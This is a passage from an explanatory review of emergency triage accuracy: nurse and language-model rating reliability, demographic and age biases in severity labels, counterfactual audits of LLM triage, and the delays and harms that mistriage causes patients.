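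These results probably do not translate directly into error rates at the triage desk. People who write standard cases usually want to test every level and the difficult boundaries between them, while a real department sees many patients whose level is obvious. Sax and colleagues found undertriage in only 3.3% of visits, though they used a different standard to judge it.

### Agreement on live patients

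A written case is also easier to triage in one respect, because its writer has already chosen the facts. With a live patient, one nurse may ask about blood thinners and another may not, and the patient may describe the pain differently to the second nurse.

*Reliability and validity of the emergency severity index for pediatric triage* (2009) measured agreement on written cases and live patients at five sites. On 40 written cases, 155 nurses reached a weighted kappa of 0.77. When a triage nurse and a research nurse independently rated 498 actual children, the kappa was 0.57. The nurses were least consistent about the most and least urgent children, babies under one year, and children who were ill rather than injured. Different people rated the written cases and the live patients, so the format may not explain the whole gap. The lower figure is still the better guide to practice, but later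 papers that cite the study can omit it. Hopman, Talsma and colleagues (2025), in *Aspects of triage for infants*, report the 0.77 and list "high interrater reliability" among the advantages of the ESI, but do not mention the 0.57.

Agreement on live patients is sometimes higher. In the first validation of the ESI, *Reliability and validity of a new five-level triage instrument* (2000), pairs of raters triaged 493 adults at two urban hospitals without seeing each other's answers. Weighted kappa was 0.80. But only 12 patients were at level 1, so the study provides little evidence about agreement on the sickest patients. The researchers were also testing their own scale in their own hospitals. In an early Boston study, *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, nurses and a researcher chose the same level for 77% of patients and were one level apart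 for 22%.

Kim, Cho and colleagues found much lower agreement with a modified ESI at three Korean emergency departments. Residents, interns and nurses each rated 2,724 actual patients. Weighted kappa was 0.60 between residents and interns, 0.54 between residents and nurses, and 0.45 between interns and nurses. These differences suggest that part of the disagreement comes from training, since doctors and nurses may look for different things in the same patient.

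Other studies compare the nurse's level with one that somebody assigns afterwards. Tanabe and colleagues did this in 2004 with the records of 403 patients at an academic hospital and found agreement of 0.89. This figure measures something different from the 0.80 in the first validation, although the two are often listed together. Researchers working from a record do not question or examine the patient themselves, so that source of disagreement is missing.

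At the Brazilian hospital that Hinson and colleagues studied, in Porto Alegre, the treating physician also enters an ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing what care the patient received and how the visit turned out. The researchers grouped the levels into three tiers (levels 1 and 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5). The nurse's and physician's levels fell in different tiers in 16,426 of 96,071 adult visits, or 17%.

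The published percentages imply that nurses gave level 3 to about 2,700 patients whom physicians later placed at level 1 or 2. Nurses therefore placed at least one in seven of the patients in the physicians' top tier too low. The overall rate of 17% is about half of Kaiser's 32.2% mistriage rate, but merging the levels hides any disagreement within a tier. The nurse's level also guided the patient's care, which may have moved the physician's later rating closer to it.

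Hinson and colleagues cite a review in which agreement ranges from 0.46 to 0.91 across studies. The range reflects differences in the cases, the raters and the formula used to calculate agreement, as well as in how well nurses triage. A single coefficient is therefore weak evidence that labels are reliable enough to use as weights. The full table of agreement is more useful because it shows how many patients the raters place on opposite sides of the boundary that determines treatment.

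### Language models as raters

Reliability is easier to test in a language model than in a nurse, because the model can triage hundreds of patients and then triage them again with no memory of its first answers. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They showed models two patients at a time, because a model's ranking of a long list can depend on the order of the list. The prompt included a description of the five ESI levels and each patient's complaint, vital signs, medicines and demographic details, and the model chose which patient should be seen first. An algorithm then combined these choices into one ranking.

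The models sometimes named one patient as more urgent and then, in the same answer, gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used another model to extract the final choice from each answer.

A model's answers can also contradict one another. Suppose it puts a man with chest pain ahead of a woman with a fever, the woman ahead of a man with a severe headache, and the man with the headache ahead of the man with chest pain. No queue can satisfy all three judgements, which together are called a circular triad. If the model's judgements include many of these triads, a patient's place depends partly on how the algorithm resolves the contradictions, which Pokharel and colleagues regard as unfair in itself.

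The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), measures how common circular triads are:

ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

T is the number of circular triads and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible with n patients, which is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. One does not have to inspect every set of three to find T. If sᵢ is the number of comparisons that patient i wins, then

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − [s₁(s₁ − 1)/2 + … + sₙ(sₙ − 1)/2]

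Suppose one of five patients wins all four comparisons, one loses all four, and the other three form a circle and win two each. There are ten sets of three, and the sum in brackets is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9, so T is 10 − 9 = 1. The maximum is 5, so ζ is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A model whose choices contained no circles would have a ζ of 1, and one that chose at random for each pair would score close to 0 in a large group.

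ζ describes a single run. To see whether a second run gives the same ranking, the researchers used Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it picked a random order for each run and answered every comparison to match that order, ζ would be 1 but τ would be around 0. If it gave the same contradictory answers in every run, τ would be 1 but ζ would be low.

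Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on 500 emergency patients. In the table, the share of circular triads follows from ζ:

| Model | ζ | Share of circular triads | τ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (8 billion) | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

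Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ, both in the triage data and in three datasets about housing for homeless people. The researchers conclude that someone who checks only one measure could choose the wrong model. The triage data support this only weakly, because the three values of τ differ by only about 0.002 and each comes from a single pair of runs. In all three models, the two runs put about 5% of pairs in opposite orders. The contrast is much clearer in the data on homeless families, where Qwen had a τ of 0.93 and a ζ of 0.79, while Llama had a τ of 0.88 and a ζ of 0.87.

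τ also depends on how many comparisons the model makes. To save computing time, each run used a random 40% of the possible pairs, so the two runs differed partly because they asked different questions. In a simulation with 30 patients, τ rose from about 0.55 when the runs used 20% of pairs to 1 when they used all of them, while ζ stayed the same on average. The researchers therefore suggest collecting more comparisons if ζ is high but τ is low. If ζ is low, more comparisons will not make the judgements consistent.

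Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as they added patients. In a standard model of noisy comparisons, in which patients sit at equal steps along a scale and most mistakes involve close neighbours, the share would fall towards zero. They infer that the language models' mistakes do not follow this pattern. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, so groups of every size had about the same mix of easy and close comparisons, and the average share should stay constant anyway. For the same reason, a trial with 30 patients, or 435 comparisons, gives a reasonable estimate of ζ for a much larger group.

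The three models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their scores do not show what those systems would achieve. High agreement between runs of one model does not mean that another rater would produce the same ranking. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, nurses in Saudi Arabia also agreed more closely with their own earlier answers (0.87) than senior and junior nurses agreed with each other (weighted kappa 0.77).

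Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias. For example, a model might rank every patient correctly except that it always treats those over 80 as slightly less urgent than they are. Its answers would fit a single order, so ζ would be 1, and it would repeat them in each run, so τ would be 1. In the researchers' simulations, a high ζ went with an accurate ranking, but all the simulated errors were random. The researchers did not test whether the models' rankings of real patients were accurate.

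Kappa also can't detect mistakes that raters share. If two nurses are both reassured by a pulse of 85 in a woman whose beta blockers are masking internal bleeding, they agree perfectly and both undertriage her. Adding raters helps only when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three raters misses 20% of urgent patients. If they miss patients independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same patients, the vote still misses 20%, and the errors don't show up as disagreement.

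## Patients whose severity is underestimated more often

Comparing groups of patients can reveal errors that all raters share, such as rating one group as less urgent than equally sick patients in another. However, it is hard to determine which patients are equally sick.

### Moving patients up from lower levels

Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million visits to four emergency departments in the United States. They used an automated version of the ESI rules to assign each visit a second level to compare with the nurse's. They then matched comparable patients from different ethnic groups and compared the odds that nurses had assigned them level 2. The gaps were largest among patients whom the rules rated as lower risk, because nurses more often moved White patients up to a more urgent level.

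A count of missed emergencies would overlook much of this bias. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients visit a department, and the rules put 100 of each group at level 2 and the rest at level 3. The numbers here are invented:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 under the rules | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, level 2 from the nurse | 90 | 90 |
| Level 3 under the rules | 900 | 900 |
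| Of these, level 2 from the nurse | 180 | 108 |
| All patients with level 2 from the nurse | 270 | 198 |

The nurses miss ten high-risk patients in each group, so sensitivity is 90% for both and an audit of undertriage shows no difference. Specificity is 80% for White patients and 88% for Black patients, so an audit of overall accuracy would show more mistakes with White patients. The extra mistakes are overtriage, which gets those patients seen sooner.

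The bias affects both the queue and the weights. A Black patient who stays at level 3 waits behind people who are no sicker, most of them White. If level 2 has a weight of 10 and level 3 a weight of 1, the weights of lower-risk White patients average 2.8 and those of lower-risk Black patients average 2.1. A model trained with these weights would put about a third more emphasis on assessing the White patients correctly.

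Using the rules' levels instead of the nurses' would remove the gap in this example and reduce the number of level 2 patients from 468 to 200. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the nurses moved 288 people up. If some of them looked grey and were struggling to breathe, the rules would put them back at level 3 because nobody had typed those signs into a field.

Nurses also gave non-White patients less urgent ESI levels in a study of 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments for five common complaints (Solomon 2023, *Non-white patients assigned less severe triage scores*). In the Kaiser study of adults, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage (Brooks 2024, *Triage*). Since nurses undertriaged 3.3% of all visits, the 18.5% increase amounts to about 0.6 percentage points.

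Correcting patients' acuity levels would not remove every disparity in waiting times, because some patients are treated ahead of others with the same level. Healthcare Dive describes a study of this practice, which found that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to be treated ahead of others, as were patients insured through Medicare or Medicaid. Men were more likely than women to be treated ahead.

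### Children with behavioural symptoms

Comparisons between groups can depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. In the 15 children's emergency departments that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, nurses undertriaged 8.1% of visits by Hispanic children, 8.3% by Black children and 8.5% by White children. But after the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the child's age and language, the time of arrival and several other factors, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children.

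The gap in the adjusted odds of undertriage comes from the adjustment, not from leaving out the overtriaged majority. The adjusted odds compare undertriaged visits only with correctly triaged ones. The unadjusted odds for Hispanic and Black children, calculated the same way, are within 2% of those for White children.

Differences between hospitals can cause this. Suppose hospital A undertriages 4% of White and 6% of Hispanic children, while hospital B undertriages 12% of White and 18% of Hispanic children. If half of the White children and five-sixths of the Hispanic children go to hospital A, both groups have an overall rate of 8%. Yet a Hispanic child at either hospital is 50% more likely to be undertriaged than a White child at the same hospital. The overall rate measures the total burden on each group, while the adjusted rate better reflects how nurses treat the children they see.

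Black children also had 17% higher odds of overtriage, so nurses' levels for them were less accurate in both directions. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that some clinicians perceive Black youths as older or more aggressive than they are, which could lead to more urgent levels. Children whose preferred language was Spanish had 31% higher odds of undertriage than English speakers and 10% lower odds of overtriage. This pattern of underestimation fits the definition of label bias more closely. It also suggests a practical remedy, which is to use professional interpreters more often, since emergency departments routinely underuse them.

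The reference standard may be biased too. It counts a child at level 2 as undertriaged if staff give an emergency drug within an hour, and the list of drugs includes injections used to restrain agitated patients. If staff sedate Black children more readily, more of them will count as undertriaged even if the nurses assessed them correctly. The standard also counts a stable child at level 3 as overtriaged if the department uses fewer than two types of resource, so a child who should have had a blood test and a scan but got neither would count as overtriaged. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that unequal care after triage could create such mismatches. They also caution that with so many visits, some statistically significant differences may not matter clinically.

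### Patients aged 80 and over

For the oldest patients, the same level goes with a much higher risk. Nguyen calculated how often adults aged 18 to 64 at each ESI level died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours, and then applied those rates to patients aged 80 and over. The older group had 1.96 times as many critical outcomes as the rates predicted. The published counts give approximate risks for each level:

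| ESI level | Risk at 18 to 64 | Risk at 80 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 46.7% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 14.7% | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.54 |

Too few patients at levels 4 and 5 had a critical outcome for a reliable comparison.

If a developer set the weight of each level equal to its risk among younger adults, the 49,731 stays by patients aged 80 and over would have a total weight of about 3,230, although 6,338 of them had a critical outcome. The oldest patients would therefore receive about 51% of the weight that their risk warrants, and only 28% at level 3.

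The consequences differ between the three uses of a severity label. In a queue, the order of the levels still holds, because an older patient at level 3 has a lower risk than a younger one at level 2. But within a level, an 85-year-old with a 3.3% risk and a 30-year-old with a 0.9% risk wait in order of arrival. When the label is used to weight errors, the full underestimate affects the weights, and a model's mistakes about older patients can receive half the penalty they should.

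A threshold for action can fail completely for older patients if the system's risk estimates come from younger adults. Suppose a system asks a nurse to recheck any waiting patient whose risk is above 2%, which is the right threshold if a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless check. Using the risk for younger adults, the system will assign everyone at level 3 a risk of 0.9% and never request a recheck for them. Patients aged 80 and over at that level have a risk of 3.3%, so it should always request one for them.

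Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 56% of patients aged 80 and over, compared with 33% of those aged 18 to 64, and they missed a smaller share of the older patients who had a critical outcome. This bias therefore does not come from nurses dismissing older people. But they gave urgent levels to many older patients without a critical outcome, so specificity was only 48.8%, against 69.0% in younger adults. The levels also ranked older patients less well. When a patient with a critical outcome was compared with one without, the first had the more urgent level about 75% of the time in the older group and 82% in the younger, counting ties as half. The difference was small among patients who came by ambulance and much larger among those who walked in.

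Age may weaken the signs that triage depends on. Nguyen notes that older people with acute illness often have less fever and vaguer complaints, and that their breathing speeds up less when their oxygen falls. Cutoffs set for all adults would then distinguish sick patients from well ones less clearly at age 80. Nurses might also apply the rules differently to older patients, and Nguyen could not tell which explanation was correct without reviewing the charts.

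A queue should give priority where it prevents the most harm, which is not always where the risk is highest. Some older patients die from illnesses that faster treatment would not have changed, and the data do not include frailty, other illnesses or patients' wishes about intensive care. Separate weights by age would therefore need testing, as would other group-by-group corrections to a queue. Nguyen cites a Finnish study in which adjusting two triage methods for age improved the prediction of some outcomes but not others.

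### Whether language models repeat the pattern

In a counterfactual audit, researchers give a language model the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex, race or another social detail. Researchers can't do this with a real patient. If the answers differ systematically, the changed detail must be responsible.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, used a language model to look for bias in nurses' decisions. They trained Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to predict the triage levels that nurses had assigned at Bordeaux University Hospital. It agreed with the nurses (weighted kappa 0.72) about as well as nurses agree with one another in published studies. A second model then rewrote 72,444 records left out of the first model's training, changing male patients to female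 and female patients to male. Two reviewers checked 750 of the rewritten notes from Bordeaux and a second dataset and judged none a failure.

Changing the patient's sex changed the predicted level in 8.4% of the Bordeaux cases, but most of the changes cancelled out. On balance, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent level. The average difference was 0.011 of a level, which the researchers describe as unlikely to matter for any individual patient. When they repeated the experiment on records from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, the percentage-point difference was 2.2. At both hospitals, the difference was largest at level 3.

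They also trained a model on the Boston records with all references to sex removed. The original model's predictions were on average 0.033 of a level more urgent for men than for women, and this gap disappeared in the retrained model. Agreement with the nurses did not fall, so the model did not need the patient's sex to predict the nurses' decisions.

The Bordeaux records also included the nurse's sex. The skew against female patients was strongest when the nurse was a woman and close to zero when the nurse was a man. Guerra-Adames and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a real pattern in the records, because random errors in the model should not depend on who did the triage.

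Models that developers have not trained on a hospital's own decisions differ widely. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs of cases from the Boston records, changed the patient's sex and first name, and gave both versions to five models. They also tried a version of the prompt that left out name, age and sex. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the female version more often got the less urgent level. The last column follows from the ratio and the share of pairs that changed, and it uses the same measure as the 1.1 and 2.2 points above:

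| Model | Pairs with different levels | The same, without name, age and sex | Ratio | Net difference against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

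Two models disadvantaged women, and Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small, the ratio was statistically indistinguishable from 1. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current systems behave.

The third column casts doubt on Young and Matthews' use of the share of pairs with different levels as evidence that all five models are sensitive to gender. With name, age and sex removed, the two versions of a case should be the same text, apart from any remaining gendered wording. DeepSeek still gave different levels to 11.9% of these pairs, and Nemotron to 63.5%, so most of these two models' changes seem to be random variation between runs. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should favour neither sex. DeepSeek's ratio fell from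 2.15 to 1.00 when the details were removed, as it should if the patient's identity had caused the imbalance.

The net difference also changes the comparison with the French study. Young and Matthews describe their effects as substantially larger than the 2.1% they quote for Bordeaux, but the current version of the Bordeaux paper gives 1.1%, and they compare a percentage with a ratio. As a ratio, the Bordeaux result is about 1.3, close to Gemini 3 Flash's.

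Effects can be larger for particular complaints than on average. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the female version in 91 pairs and to the male version in 10. Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's overall ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result for race and social circumstances. The team tested ten open models on 352 children's cases, adding one detail at a time, such as the child's race, insurance or need for an interpreter. The prompt told the models to ignore such details. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that the team had trained on nurses' triage levels and handbook cases changed its answer in 5.3% of tests, compared with 16.0% for the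 same model without this training and 40.8% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

The trained model showed no sign of a disadvantage for Black or Hispanic children. Of 352 cases, it chose a less urgent level in 12 (3.4%) after the researchers added that the child was White, in 9 (2.6%) after they added that the child was Black, and in 6 (1.7%) after they added that the child was Hispanic. Differences this small could easily be chance. Adding that an interpreter was needed also had little effect. The model did respond to added information, since it raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure.

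This result does not show that the nurses whose triage levels the model learned from were unbiased. Aljohani and colleagues do not list race among the fields in the hospital's records. A model cannot learn a direct link between race and urgency if its training data omits race, but it could still learn a bias from the wording of the notes. The audit would not detect that bias because the notes stay the same in every version. In the Bordeaux experiment, by contrast, the data given to the model included each patient's sex.

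Without the extra training, Qwen often erred in the opposite direction from the nurses in the American studies. It chose a more urgent level in 17.1% of cases when the child needed an interpreter and in 4.8% when the child spoke English. Housing instability raised the urgency in 15.6% of cases and stable housing in 0.6%. These errors move disadvantaged children ahead of others for reasons unrelated to their condition.

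A model can be racially biased even when it isn't given patients' race. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and that White patients arrived by ambulance more often than Black patients at the same triage level. The model could therefore favour White patients. Aljohani and colleagues describe a similar problem in an algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for illness and so understated Black patients' needs. Zhang's results come from one small model, and ambulance arrival can be a legitimate clue to how sick someone is.

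### Whether unrecorded differences explain the gaps

All these studies rely on written records, which omit some of what a nurse can see. Young and Matthews list some of the details missing from their cases, including the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing and ability to walk. If men or White patients tend to look sicker than other people with the same recorded details, nurses may be right to give them more urgent levels. The researchers whom Healthcare Dive cites offer a similar possible explanation for queue-jumping, that White and privately insured patients may more often arrive with a referral and a care plan from their own doctor, but they also suggest that these patients are more likely to push for faster care.

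Matching patients accounts only for recorded differences. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) used propensity scores to compare patients at one American hospital. A propensity score estimates how likely a person is to belong to a particular group, given their other characteristics, so comparing people with similar scores balances those characteristics between the groups. The study also adjusted for vital signs and diagnoses, but adjusting for diagnosis can hide bias as well as remove it. If a nurse and then a doctor dismiss a woman's heart attack as anxiety, the analysis will compare her with men diagnosed with anxiety, and her triage level will look correct.

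Guerra-Adames and colleagues reply that their method rules out one version of the objection. Even if men are sicker than women on average, that difference cannot affect the comparison, because the audit compares two versions of the same case. They accept that the patient's sex may have influenced what the nurse originally wrote down.

The reply is incomplete because the model learned from nurses who could see things that the notes omit. Suppose men with abdominal pain tend to wait longer than women before coming to hospital and arrive looking paler. A nurse who gives level 2 to every pale patient treats the sexes equally. But if she does not record the pallor, the model may learn that men with abdominal pain are often level 2, and assign a less urgent level when the researchers change the patient's sex from male to female. The audit would then find bias in the model even though the nurse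 had none.

The model's bias would still be harmful. It would use sex as a substitute for pallor, so it would rate a pale woman's severity too low and that of a man with a healthy colour too high. Unrecorded differences can therefore justify the nurses' ratings without making it safe to train a model on them. Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses about what nurses do, and say that clinicians or patient outcomes would have to confirm them.

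Outcomes provide a partial check on the models too. Young and Matthews found that men and women were admitted at nearly the same rate at each level DeepSeek assigned; the largest gap was 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that a given level meant much the same for both sexes, despite the ratio of 2.15. But a bias of this size would barely change the admission rates. About 58% of women at DeepSeek's level 2 were admitted, and 43% of those at level 3. If one in twenty of the women at level 3 belonged at level 2, they would raise the admission rate at level 3 by less than one point. Doctors also decide who is admitted, and the same bias could affect their decisions.

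A similar check could show why nurses moved more White patients up. In the invented example, nurses raised 180 White and 108 Black patients from level 3 to level 2. If 5% of the raised patients in each group turned out to be critically ill, the nurses probably responded to real signs of danger in both groups. If 3% of the raised White patients and 6% of the raised Black patients did, the nurses probably required stronger signs before they moved a Black patient up. This test can mislead, because earlier treatment prevents some critical illness among the patients moved up.

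## What a wrong triage level costs the patient

A patient whose triage level is too low may wait longer for tests and treatment, and their condition can worsen in the meantime. After estimating how often levels are wrong, the Kaiser researchers measured these delays in the same 21 departments. They first studied three emergencies in which delay is dangerous, then 5.3 million visits of all kinds.

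### Delays in three emergencies

*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025) covers 5,929 adults. Of these, 915 had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and 480 had an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery). The other 4,534 had a major heart attack of a type that shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. By the Kaiser rules, nurses undertriaged 36.7% of the 5,929, compared with 3.3% of all adult visits.

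The researchers measured the time from arrival to key orders and adjusted for age, other illnesses, vital signs, main complaint and other recorded differences:

| Condition | Minutes from arrival to | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| | Order for a blood pressure drug | 85.0 | 118.3 | 33.3 |
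| | Leaving the department | 142.6 | 150.3 | 7.7 |
| Aortic dissection | Order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 |
| | Order for a beta blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
| | Leaving the department | 295 | 359 | 64 |
| Major heart attack | Order for an ECG | under 5 | under 5 | under 1 |

The paper's abstract gives the two drug delays the wrong way round, with 33.3 minutes for dissection and 17.6 for haemorrhage.

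For haemorrhage, the delays may not matter much. The researchers doubt that 2.4 minutes makes a clinical difference, and the 7.7 minutes could be due to chance. The 33.3-minute delay applies only to the 54% of patients who had an order for the drug, and there is limited evidence on whether lowering blood pressure early helps them. The paper also gives no usable margin of error for this delay. On the logarithmic scale, it reports the difference as 4.8, which would mean the undertriaged patients waited more than 100 times as long as the others. That figure is probably the logarithm of their 118-minute wait, entered by mistake.

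The delays for dissection are more worrying. Earlier studies estimated the death rate for tears in the part of the aorta nearest the heart at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin, and undertriaged patients spent 64 more minutes in the department before leaving for definitive care. The recorded times for scans and drugs end when the doctor orders them, so they leave out any further wait for the scanner or the drug.

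### Why heart attack patients lost no time

Nurses assigned level 3 to 731 of the heart attack patients (16.1%), but this undertriage did not delay their ECGs. All 21 departments follow a protocol under which the triage nurse arranges a rapid ECG for anyone who might be having a heart attack. A man with chest pain gets the test within minutes whether the nurse chose level 2 or level 3, and if it shows a heart attack, he moves to the front of the queue. The protocol is a check that does not depend on the triage level, because the patient's symptoms trigger the ECG and the ECG measures his heart directly. Ambulance crews had also diagnosed some of the patients before they arrived.

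The definition of undertriage explains part of the result. A patient at level 2 counts as undertriaged if a lifesaving intervention follows within an hour, including transfer to the catheterisation laboratory, where cardiologists reopen the blocked artery. A level 2 patient who gets there in 55 minutes is therefore undertriaged, but would be correctly triaged if the transfer took 65 minutes. Across the three conditions, at least 939 of the 2,175 undertriaged patients were at level 2, so fast treatment put many people in the undertriaged group. ECG orders for undertriaged patients came slightly sooner than those for correctly triaged patients, which the protocol alone would not explain. The typical order came within five minutes in both groups, which is better evidence for the protocol.

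Older data from Ontario show that the triage level can matter for heart attacks too. Relias Media's *Pinpoint Triage Practices that Increase Your Risk of Missed MI* describes a study in which 44% of patients with this type of heart attack were given a low-acuity level. Low levels were associated with later ECGs and a 15-minute increase in the median time to treatment. The researchers extrapolated from their data to estimate that such delays killed about 100 heart attack patients a year in the province. The patients in the study came to hospital in 2000 and 2001, when the median wait for an ECG was 12 minutes.

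The same approach is harder to apply to dissection and haemorrhage. Among the Kaiser patients, 79% of those with a heart attack came in because of chest pain, but only 48% of those with a dissection reported it, and only 46% of those with a haemorrhage reported a headache. There is also no quick, cheap test for either condition. The researchers warn that trying to catch every possible case at triage would overwhelm the department.

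Children's emergency care may offer a parallel to the ECG. Berkowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays in treatment and disposition attributable to undertriage*, studied 7,245 visits by patients under 22 who were triaged at level 4 or 5 but then needed hospital admission, oxygen, an intravenous line or medicine through a nebuliser. They matched these visits with similar ones at level 3. The undertriaged patients waited longer for the nebuliser, the intravenous line and admission, but not for oxygen. A likely reason is that a finger clip shows low oxygen immediately, whatever the triage level.

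### Small average delays across 5.3 million visits

In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) compared the timeliness of care for mistriaged and correctly triaged patients, using almost exactly the same visits as their original study of mistriage. Undertriaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged high-acuity patients. Overtriaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer for care and stayed in the department 42 minutes longer than correctly triaged low-acuity patients.

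Overtriage can slow a patient down, even though a more urgent level moves them up the queue. A woman with a sprained ankle who gets level 3, for example, misses the fast track and joins the slower main stream. *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* points out that such patients also delay sicker ones there. If the extra 42 minutes applied to the 373,958 visits that the researchers had earlier classed as meaningful overtriage, they would add up to nearly seven hours of occupied space per department per day.

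The triage level may not account for the whole 42 minutes. Some of these patients probably had symptoms that looked dangerous, such as chest pain that turned out to be indigestion, and doctors would have watched them for longer at any level. The level also may not account for all of the extra 36 minutes that Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children* reports for overtriaged low-acuity children.

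### Checking the labels by hand

These comparisons depend on whether a computer correctly identifies which triage levels were wrong. In the study of three emergencies, two of the physicians who had helped write the rules reviewed 50 records without seeing the computer's labels. They agreed with more than 95% of its labels of undertriage and correct triage, but with fewer than half of its labels of overtriage.

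Many of the patients falsely labelled as overtriaged were so clearly ill that they spent very little time in the department. If an ambulance crew diagnoses a heart attack and calls ahead, the nurse rightly assigns level 1 and the patient goes straight to the catheterisation laboratory. The department's records may then show few resources used and no critical intervention, so the computer labels the patient as overtriaged. The researchers left all 118 supposedly overtriaged patients out of their analysis of delays.

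The physicians can't have reviewed many such labels, because only 2% of the study's patients had one and a random sample of 50 records would contain about one. The problem is also likely to be rarer in ordinary visits, where few patients pass straight through. In an earlier check of 200 records from all kinds of visits, reviewers agreed with the computer 96% of the time. The audit is therefore weak evidence against the 28.9% overtriage rate for all adults, but it does show that a reference standard based on the care given in one department can count a correct level as a mistake when the patient is treated elsewhere.

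### Staff who look again

An average delay of 8 minutes suggests that a wrong level is fairly harmless, and emergency departments have a plausible way to limit the harm. In JournalFeed's *Risk in the Waiting Room*, an emergency physician describes using the level to decide whom to see first, but suspects that a nurse who recognises that a child is ill will fetch a doctor at once, whatever the level. In many departments this nurse is not the one at the triage desk, so a second person assesses the patient before the doctor arrives.

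According to Kaiser Permanente, an analysis of 5.3 million visits found no increase in deaths associated with undertriage or delays, although nurses had underestimated the severity of about a third of high-acuity patients' conditions.

A second look helps less if the first label influences it, an effect that researchers on diagnostic error call triage cueing. If the triage nurse and the doctor each miss 20% of emergencies independently, 4% will get past both. But if the doctor accepts the nurse's level half the time and judges independently the other half, 12% will get past both.

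### What the averages can hide

Undertriaged patients could lose an average of 8 minutes even if 95% of them lost no time and the other 5% lost 2 hours and 40 minutes. The times in the study of three emergencies are geometric means, which behave much like medians and so give long waits even less weight than an ordinary average does. If nine patients wait 10 minutes and one waits four hours, the ordinary mean is 33 minutes but the geometric mean is only about 14.

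Deaths from delay could also be too rare to detect. Nurses gave level 3 to 146 of the patients with a dissection. If each of them lost 64 minutes and faced the full extra risk of death of 0.5% to 2% an hour, the delay would have caused between one and three deaths in five years. This estimate is probably too high, because not every tear is near the heart and some patients would have died even with prompt treatment. Even three deaths would be too few to detect among the more than 50,000 high-acuity patients whom nurses undertriaged over the same period.

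A comparison of death rates can also miss more common harm, because nurses do not choose levels at random. The patients they recognise as urgent probably look sicker in ways that the records do not capture. Suppose 5% of these patients die, and 4% of the undertriaged patients would die even with prompt care. If the delay raises the second figure to 5%, the death rates match and the study finds no effect, although the delay has killed one undertriaged patient in 100. The comparison could also overstate the harm from undertriage, since the undertriaged patients had more long-term illnesses and more recent hospital care. The researchers adjusted for such recorded differences but could not adjust for how a patient looked.

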